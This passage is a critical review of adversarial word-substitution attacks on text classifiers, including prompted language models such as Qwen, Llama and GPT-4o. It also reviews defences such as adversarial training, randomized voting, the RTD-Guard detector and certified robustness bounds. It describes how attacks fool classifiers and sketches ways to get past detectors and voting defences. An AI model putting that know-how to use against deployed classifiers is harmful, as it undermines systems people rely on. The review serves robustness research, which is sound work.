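With no successes in seven attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 35%. RoBERTa and Flan-T5 also faced different attacks, so their results in the table aren't directly comparable. A summary elsewhere in the paper lists RoBERTa's original accuracy as 20% instead of 35%, and the methods section describes RoBERTa as answering questions about Wikipedia articles rather than judging sentiment.

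The accuracies suggest a more basic problem, that the output layers may never have been trained for the task. Guessing between positive and negative would be right half the time, and a properly fine-tuned BERT exceeds 85% on such sentences. A classifier that gives nearly every text the same label is very hard to attack but useless. When Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues ran TextFooler against a working RoBERTa sentiment classifier, the attack succeeded on 99.4% of the reviews.

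### Size, pretraining and prompting

*PivotAttack* provides the clearest evidence on prompting. It attacked Qwen2.5-1.5B both when the model was only prompted to classify and after it was fine-tuned, so size and pretraining were the same.

| Dataset | BERT, fine-tuned | Qwen, prompted | Qwen, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo! Answers | 39.7% | 93.5% | 46.2% |
| MR | 47.5% | 44.1% | 32.1% |
| SST-2 | 30.6% | 52.6% | 29.6% |
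| Amazon reviews | 15.5% | 21.8% | 6.5% |
| Yelp | 9.7% | 16.1% | 3.9% |

Fine-tuning made Qwen harder to fool on every dataset. The prompted version was easier to fool than BERT on four of the five, although Qwen has about 14 times as many parameters. Yahoo! was the most extreme case, perhaps because its topics overlap and a prompt doesn't specify the dataset's boundaries between them. After fine-tuning, Qwen did better than BERT on the sentiment datasets, though only barely on SST-2, and worse on topic classification. Greater size or newer pretraining may therefore help somewhat, but less than fine-tuning does.

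*SEP-Attack* seems to contradict this, since its texts fooled the prompted models less often than they fooled BERT (32–42% against 58.8% on AG's News). But those texts were made using substitute classifiers trained for the same task as BERT, which probably learn many of the same word cues. A prompted model hasn't learned those cues from that training, so texts aimed at them should transfer to it less well. The same applies to *LBA*, where GPT-4o correctly labelled 87.4% of the AG's News items that had fooled BERT, against 89.4% of the originals. This result is useful to anyone facing an attacker who can practise only on BERT, but it doesn't measure resistance to a direct attack.

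Formento and colleagues provide the best comparison of model sizes. They attacked Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o with 20 candidates per word, on samples of apparently about 100 texts. The success rate was 25.9% for Llama and 14.6% for GPT-4o on SST-2, 24.6% and 9.2% on AG's News, and 60.0% and 29.7% on StrategyQA. Higher accuracy can't explain the gap on StrategyQA, where both models answered about 65% of the questions correctly before the attack. Formento and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's robustness to its larger scale, but the models were also trained differently, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size. A stronger version of the attack, which ranked the words and could replace up to 20 of them, raised the success rate against GPT-4o on AG's News to 14.8% but needed 412 queries per success.

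Models of similar size can differ in how easily they are fooled. Vicuna 7B is a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 7B, so it shares its pretraining with the Llama 2 chat model in *LBA*, yet the attack fooled it 12 points more often on Yelp. *ZeroGAR* (2026) found that newer models can be more vulnerable than older ones. It tested classifiers that label linked items in a network from their text. When the text was attacked, classifiers built on Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3-8B lost over 22% of their accuracy, compared with 16% for Vicuna 7B. *ZeroGAR* suggests that models with better text understanding rely more on the text, and so lose more accuracy when it is misleading. The result may not carry over to ordinary topic classification or to attacks that only swap synonyms.

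Randomness could also explain some of the apparent fragility of prompted models. Gemma 3 changed its answer on 39.8% of Yelp reviews after PivotAttack had altered an average of 0.6% of the words, or about one word in a typical review. If a model's answers vary from one run to the next, 100 queries give the attacker 100 chances of a wrong label, even if the replacements have no effect. Formento and colleagues mostly kept the temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, close to zero. When they raised it to 0.7, their attack's success rate against Mistral on AG's News rose from 38.3% to 78.4%, although the rate of a rival label-only attack fell from 20.0% to 10.8%. Submitting each unaltered text 100 times would show how many of the successes could have occurred without any word changes.

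## Defences and what they achieve

The most obvious defence is adversarial training, which means retraining the classifier on texts that have fooled it, each with its original label. Researchers disagree about how much this helps.

### Retraining on attacked texts

In a preliminary experiment, Jin and colleagues attacked the MR and SNLI training texts, added the altered texts that had fooled BERT to the training sets, and retrained BERT. After-attack accuracy rose modestly, from 11.5% to 18.7% on MR and from 4.0% to 8.3% on SNLI. TextFooler also had to change more words (21.0% instead of 16.7% on MR). Assuming the retrained classifier's accuracy on unaltered MR sentences was still 86.0%, the attack success rate fell only from 87% to 78%.

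Morris and colleagues also tested retraining on altered texts, using MR and more repetitions. From 9,595 training sentences, TextFooler produced 7,382 altered texts that fooled BERT, and their stricter TFAdjusted produced 825. They fine-tuned five classifiers on the original training set and five on each set enlarged with one attack's altered texts, then attacked them all using 1,000 test sentences. On average, retraining made no significant difference to robustness.

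Hauser and colleagues' results differed between their two datasets. The table gives TextFooler's success rate against BERT and the time each kind of training took.

| Training | AG's News: success | AG's News: time | Yelp: success | Yelp: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.0% | 19 minutes | 90.5% | 32 minutes |
| Retraining on TextFooler's texts | 56.2% | 45 hours | 95.1% | 57 hours |
| New attacks generated throughout training | 34.5% | 160 hours | 59.5% | 108 hours |
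| Random substitution | 52.4% | 5.5 hours | 29.8% | 9 hours |

Chance may explain some of the disagreement. Morris and colleagues found that robustness varied a lot between classifiers trained on the same texts, and even between epochs (passes through the training set) of a single classifier. They suggest that Jin and colleagues may have trained only one classifier per training set and seen an improvement by chance.

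The number of added texts doesn't explain the results well. Hauser and colleagues added 103,026 altered texts for AG's News, far more than Morris and colleagues used for MR. But they added even more for Yelp (179,335), and the classifier became slightly easier to fool.

They suspect that the altered Yelp reviews were too similar to the originals to teach the classifier much, since they often differed by only a word or two. By the same reasoning, retraining should do little on MR, where the attack changes about three words in an average sentence. This prediction fits Morris and colleagues' result better than Jin and colleagues'.

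When a classifier is retrained, TextFooler queries the new version to find the words it depends on, rather than reusing its old altered texts. Generating new attacks throughout training should therefore work better than adding a fixed set of altered texts, and it did on both datasets. However, the classifiers trained this way also ran for more epochs (12 instead of 2 on AG's News, and 5 instead of 2 on Yelp), which may have contributed.

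Some altered texts no longer fit their original labels, so training on them teaches the classifier mistakes. Morris and colleagues found that accuracy on unaltered test sentences fell slightly after training on texts from TextFooler and rose slightly after training on those from TFAdjusted.

### Retraining the genre classifier

Lepekhin and Sharoff retrained their XLM-R genre classifier on the original corpus plus the texts that TextFooler had altered successfully. They then tested it on unaltered texts from other sources:

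| Test texts | No altered texts added | Attack with 15 candidates per word | 30 candidates | 50 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 74.7% ± 2.6 | 79.6% ± 1.1 | 77.1% ± 1.0 | 77.6% ± 2.9 |
| Russian | 76.0% ± 0.3 | 75.6% ± 0.8 | 75.5% ± 0.9 | 75.6% ± 0.5 |

English accuracy rose by at most 4.9 points, while Russian accuracy didn't improve. Lepekhin and Sharoff conclude from the column for 15 candidates that the quality of the altered texts matters more than their number. But the differences between the last three columns are small compared with the spreads, so the evidence for this is weak.

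The paper also gives results by genre, but it seems to have swapped the captions of its English and Russian tables. The table captioned as English gives a recall (the share of a genre's texts that the classifier finds) of 0.857 for legal texts and 0.300 for academic ones. These are 12 out of 14 and 6 out of 20, and the Russian test set has exactly 14 legal and 20 academic texts. The English test set has 400 texts in every genre, and no whole number out of 400 rounds to 0.857. Weighting the recalls in this table by the Russian genre counts gives an overall accuracy of 76.4%, close to the reported Russian figure. (This assumes that the recall of 0.813 for instructions is a misprint for 0.513, which is the value that fits the printed F1.)

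With the captions corrected, the Russian results show that retraining raised the classifier's recall for instructions from 51% to 72% and lowered its recall for arguments from 68% to 50%. Its overall accuracy stayed the same.

The English results have a different problem, because the paper reports them in two tables with different baselines. Every English genre has 400 test texts, so the average recall equals the accuracy, which is about 78% in one baseline and 72% in the other. Accuracy after retraining is about 79% in both tables, a gain of one point or eight, depending on the baseline. Both baselines could be single runs of a classifier that averages 74.7% with a spread of 2.6 points, in which case the average is the fairest comparison. Retraining also lowered recall for legal texts from 76% or 67%, depending on the baseline, to 49%.

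Higher accuracy on unaltered texts is useful, but it isn't evidence that the classifier resists attack. Measuring resistance would require running TextFooler against the retrained classifier on texts outside its training set. Lepekhin and Sharoff state that the same attacks cannot break the texts in the new collection, but they give no figures for a new attack. If they mean the altered texts they added to the training set, the classifier could have learned those texts.

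The English gain may not have come from TextFooler's particular substitutions, because adding altered copies also gives the classifier more training on texts it found difficult. A comparison with random synonym replacements in the same texts would show whether those substitutions mattered.

### Random substitution and voting

Hauser and colleagues made such random replacements the basis of their own defence. During training, they use the classifier's internal gradients to find the most important 40% of the words in each text, leaving out stop words. They replace each of these words w with a random candidate from the counter-fitted embeddings, choosing candidate v_i with probability

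p(v_i) = [1 − cos(w, v_i)] / Σ_j [1 − cos(w, v_j)].

The sampling favours less similar words, which attacks also tend to use. For example, three candidates with similarities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 have an 11%, 33% and 56% chance of being chosen. The classifier then trains on both the original and altered texts.

On AG's News, this training alone did about as well as retraining on texts generated by TextFooler, and on Yelp it did much better. It also took a fraction of the time. Training on unusual synonyms evidently helps a classifier even when they don't come from a real attack.

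The second part of the defence operates when the classifier is in use. For each incoming text, the program makes eight copies, each with a random 40% of the words (again without stop words) replaced by candidates from the embeddings. It adds up the classifier's raw scores for the eight copies and predicts the label with the highest total:

y = argmax_j Σ_i l_j(s_i),

where l_j(s_i) is the raw score of label j for copy s_i.

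| Defence | AG's News: accuracy, no attack | AG's News: TextFooler's success | Yelp: accuracy, no attack | Yelp: TextFooler's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6% | 85.0% | 97.3% | 90.5% |
| Training | 94.8% | 52.4% | 97.1% | 29.8% |
| Voting | 87.9% | 10.3% | 94.5% | 6.1% |
| Training and voting | 93.8% | 3.9% | 96.6% | 4.4% |

Voting works because the attack depends on a particular combination of words. If TextFooler has changed three words and each has a 40% chance of replacement, all three remain in only about 22% (0.6³) of the copies. Training the classifier on randomly altered texts also helps, because without it the classifier makes more mistakes on altered copies of ordinary texts.

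Masking 5% of the words at random, after the same training, reduced TextFooler's success rate to 14.1% on AG's News. Much of the benefit therefore comes from merely disturbing the text, though using synonyms does less damage to the meaning.

The figure of 3.9% is probably too optimistic, because TextFooler attacked only the trained classifier and not the voting step. Hauser and colleagues put the texts to a vote after the attack had finished, when many were probably only just misclassified. An attacker who could query the whole system would keep replacing words until the vote changed. They could also submit the same text several times, since the copies are random and the result can vary.

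Hauser and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but expect that the system would remain hard to attack. Random copies add noise to the scores, which makes it harder to tell which words matter. An attacker could average out the noise by repeating queries, though this would take more queries overall, so whether the system remains hard to attack needs to be tested by experiment.

The defender also had the advantage of knowing the attacker's candidate words, because the defence used the same embeddings and the same minimum similarity as TextFooler. When Hauser and colleagues tested the defence against PWWS and BERT-Attack, they restricted those attacks to words that also met that minimum. This restriction alone cut the attacks' success rates on AG's News to 16.4% and 20.7%, and the defence reduced them further to 2.6% and 3.7%. The test does not show how well the defence would work against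 substitutes from outside the embeddings.

### Detecting replaced words

A detector flags an altered text as suspicious instead of trying to classify it correctly. *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds one from ELECTRA, a language model whose pretraining closely resembles a word-substitution attack. In pretraining, one network replaces some words in a text with plausible alternatives, and a second, the discriminator, learns to identify the replacements. RTD-Guard uses this discriminator without further training.

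1. The discriminator gives each word or word fragment a probability of being a replacement.
2. RTD-Guard masks the five most suspicious fragments.
3. It queries the classifier with the original text x and the masked text x_m, and calculates S = [F_c(x) − F_c(x_m)]², where c is the label predicted for x.
4. It flags the text if S is above 0.09, which means that the score has changed by more than 0.3.

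In one AG's News item about an email scam, TextFooler-style substitutions turned a police "fraud squad chief" into a "hoax battalion leiter". The classifier's prediction changed from Science/Technology to World, with a score of 0.54. RTD-Guard masked most of the odd phrase, and the score for Science/Technology returned to 0.96. The score for World was then at most 0.04, a drop of at least 0.50, so S was at least 0.50², or 0.25, and the detector flagged the item.

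The next table compares RTD-Guard with three other detectors on AG's News, with BERT as the target. It gives the percentage of altered texts that each detector catches when its threshold is set to wrongly flag 10% of unaltered texts. The perplexity detector uses GPT-2, an older language model. The frequency method, by Mozes and colleagues, swaps rare words for common synonyms and checks whether the classifier's scores change. WDR deletes each word in turn and checks for unusual changes in the scores.

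| Detector | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | TFAdjusted | Seconds for 2,444 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 69.5 | 66.2 | 23.0 | 31.4 | 123 |
| Word frequency | 82.4 | 91.0 | 65.0 | 64.1 | 78 |
| WDR | 96.5 | 94.2 | 91.4 | 94.1 | 384 |
| RTD-Guard | 97.5 | 98.1 | 98.1 | 100 | 35 |

On IMDB and Yelp, RTD-Guard caught between 96% and 100% of the altered texts. It needs only two queries per text, whatever the length, while WDR needs one for every word. RTD-Guard also needs no altered texts for training.

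But a false-alarm rate of 10% is high for most uses. If 100 of 10,000 incoming texts were altered, the detector would catch about 98 of them and wrongly flag 990 ordinary texts, so only 9% of its warnings would be correct. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but also miss more attacks.

The high detection rates may partly reflect poor substitutions, since phrases like "hoax battalion leiter" are easy to spot. The result for TFAdjusted suggests that stricter similarity checks don't help an attacker much, but many of that attack's replacements are wrong forms of the original word, which a discriminator should also notice. Substitutions that hardly look out of place, such as "that charity", which fooled the genre classifier, would be a harder test.

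Zhu and colleagues did not test their method against an attacker who knows about the detector. ELECTRA is publicly available, so an attacker could run its discriminator on each candidate word and discard those it flags. This would leave fewer words to choose from, but they would be the ones the detector is most likely to miss. The method also requires the classifier's scores and a discriminator trained on the language of the text, which makes a multilingual classifier like XLM-R harder to protect.

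### Certified robustness

Testing against known attacks can't rule out a better attack. Certified robustness is a proof that no allowed substitution changes the label. If S(w) is the set of allowed synonyms for the word w, the proof for a text x with the correct label y has to show that

F(x′) = y for every x′ in which each word w is either unchanged or replaced by a member of S(w).

Even a short text has too many possible combinations of synonyms to check one by one. Interval bound propagation instead finds the range of values that the synonyms can give each number in the word vectors, then calculates the resulting ranges at each layer of the network. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is above the highest possible score for any other, the text is safe, meaning that no combination of the synonyms can change its label. The ranges tend to grow much wider than the values that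 real substitutions produce, so the method fails to certify many safe texts.

Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, limit how fast a network's output can change. They calculate a growth bound matrix M, whose entry M_ij is at least as large as the rate at which output i can change with input number j, anywhere in the allowed range. If a substitution changes input number j by δ_j, then

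|F_i(x′) − F_i(x)| ≤ Σ_j M_ij |δ_j|,

where F_i here means output i of the network. In an invented example with two input numbers, let M_ij be 0.5 and 0.2 for every output, and let the inputs change by 0.4 and 1.0. No output can then move by more than 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.4. If the outputs are the scores for the labels and the correct label leads by 1.0, the label is safe, because the lead can shrink by at most 0.8.

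Training minimises a weighted sum of the ordinary classification error and the entries of M, which makes the network less sensitive to changes in its input. On IMDB, the accuracy of a bidirectional LSTM rose from 0.2% to 76.8% under the PWWS attack, and from 89.1% to 89.6% without an attack.

These are good results against the attacks tested, but they aren't proofs of robustness. The 84.3% that the paper calls "certified robust accuracy" on IMDB is the BiLSTM's accuracy under a particle swarm attack. PWWS reduced the same classifier's accuracy to 76.8%, so a guarantee that covered both attacks' substitutions couldn't exceed that figure. A true certified accuracy would be the share of texts for which the bound proves that the label can't change.

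The bounds also cover only part of a modern classifier. Bouri and Saoud derive them for an LSTM cell, for the convolution and pooling layers of a convolutional network, and for S4, a newer type of network that processes text in sequence. For the BiLSTM, they calculate the bound only for the last cell in each direction. This leaves out the cells in between, through which a word near the middle of the text affects the last ones. They use BERT, with its parameters frozen, only to supply word vectors, and derive no bound for it. Replacing one word changes BERT's vectors for the surrounding words too, so a proof for the network on top does not cover the two combined.

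The set of allowed synonyms is also narrow, with at most the eight nearest neighbours of each word in the GloVe embeddings, within a distance of 0.5. The guarantee wouldn't apply to substitutes that attackers take from WordNet or a language model instead. GloVe also places some opposites close together, so the set may include words that should change the label.

In June 2026, Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, extended the method by also limiting how quickly the rates of change themselves vary. If T_ijk is a bound on the second derivative of output i with respect to inputs j and k, their inequality is

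|F_i(x′) − F_i(x)| ≤ Σ_j M_ij |δ_j| + ½ Σ_j Σ_k T_ijk |δ_j| |δ_k|.

The first sum is already a valid bound, so adding a second sum that can't be negative can only loosen it, although the paper describes this as a tighter guarantee. Any benefit must come from training, which pushes the network towards smoother behaviour. The paper derives the new bound for LSTMs and convolutional networks with the same set of synonyms. It doesn't help convolutional networks that use the common ReLU activation function, because their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere.

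The paper reports 90.7% certified robust accuracy on Yahoo! Answers, 23.4 points higher than the 2025 method. This figure is again accuracy under a particle swarm attack, counting only texts that the classifier got right before the attack. Accuracy without an attack was 63.3%, so the classifier still got about 57% of all texts right under attack (0.907 × 0.633).

The figures for the 2025 method come unchanged from the earlier paper. That paper seems to calculate accuracy after an attack over all texts, since none of these accuracies exceeds the accuracy without an attack. The table compares both methods on the same basis under the particle swarm attack.

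| Classifier and dataset | 2025 method | 2026 method, as reported | 2026 method, share of all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, IMDB | 84.3% | 92.3% | 73% |
| BiLSTM, IMDB | 84.3% | 92.4% | 82% |
| Convolutional, Yahoo! Answers | 67.3% | 90.7% | 57% |
| BiLSTM, Yahoo! Answers | 68.6% | 89.8% | 60% |

If this reading is right, the newer method did worse in all four cases, mostly because it reduced accuracy on unaltered texts. Bouri and colleagues would need to attack both classifiers on the same texts to settle the question.

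### Comparing defences

Bouri and Saoud also compared a dozen defences for BERT-based classifiers on IMDB, with TextFooler as the attack. These are some of the results:

| Defence | Approach | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92.1% | 10.3% |
| ASCC | Adversarial training on the region around each word and its synonyms | 87.8% | 19.4% |
| DNE | The same | 90.4% | 28.0% |
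| FreeLB | Adversarial training | 93.0% | 29.0% |
| FreeLB++ | Adversarial training | 93.2% | 45.3% |
| SAFER | Voting over randomly altered copies, with a certificate | 93.5% | 9.5% |
| RanMASK | Voting over randomly masked copies, with a certificate | 93.2% | 22.0% |
| Text-CRS | Voting over randomly altered copies, with a certificate | 91.5% | 84.4% |
| Growth bound matrix | Limits on how fast the output can change | 92.1% | 90.6% |

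Most of the adversarial training methods helped, but the classifiers still failed on more than half of the reviews. SAFER did no better than an undefended classifier, even though it comes with a robustness certificate. This can happen if the attack uses words outside the certified set, or if the certificate covers too few texts.

The growth bound result implies that TextFooler succeeded on fewer than 2% of the reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly. Most of the other defences did far worse, but Bouri and Saoud also used a different kind of classifier, keeping BERT fixed and training a smaller network on its output. Developers usually fine-tune BERT as a whole. The benefit also depends heavily on the network, since an S4 classifier trained with the same method labelled only 52.6% of the reviews correctly under TextFooler.

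TextFooler may also be too weak a test for a classifier trained this way. If replacing one word barely changes the scores, the attack has little to guide its search, even if some combination of replacements would change the label. An attacker could avoid this problem by preparing texts on an undefended classifier, as in *SEP-Attack*, altering them well past the point where its label changes, and then submitting them to the defended one.
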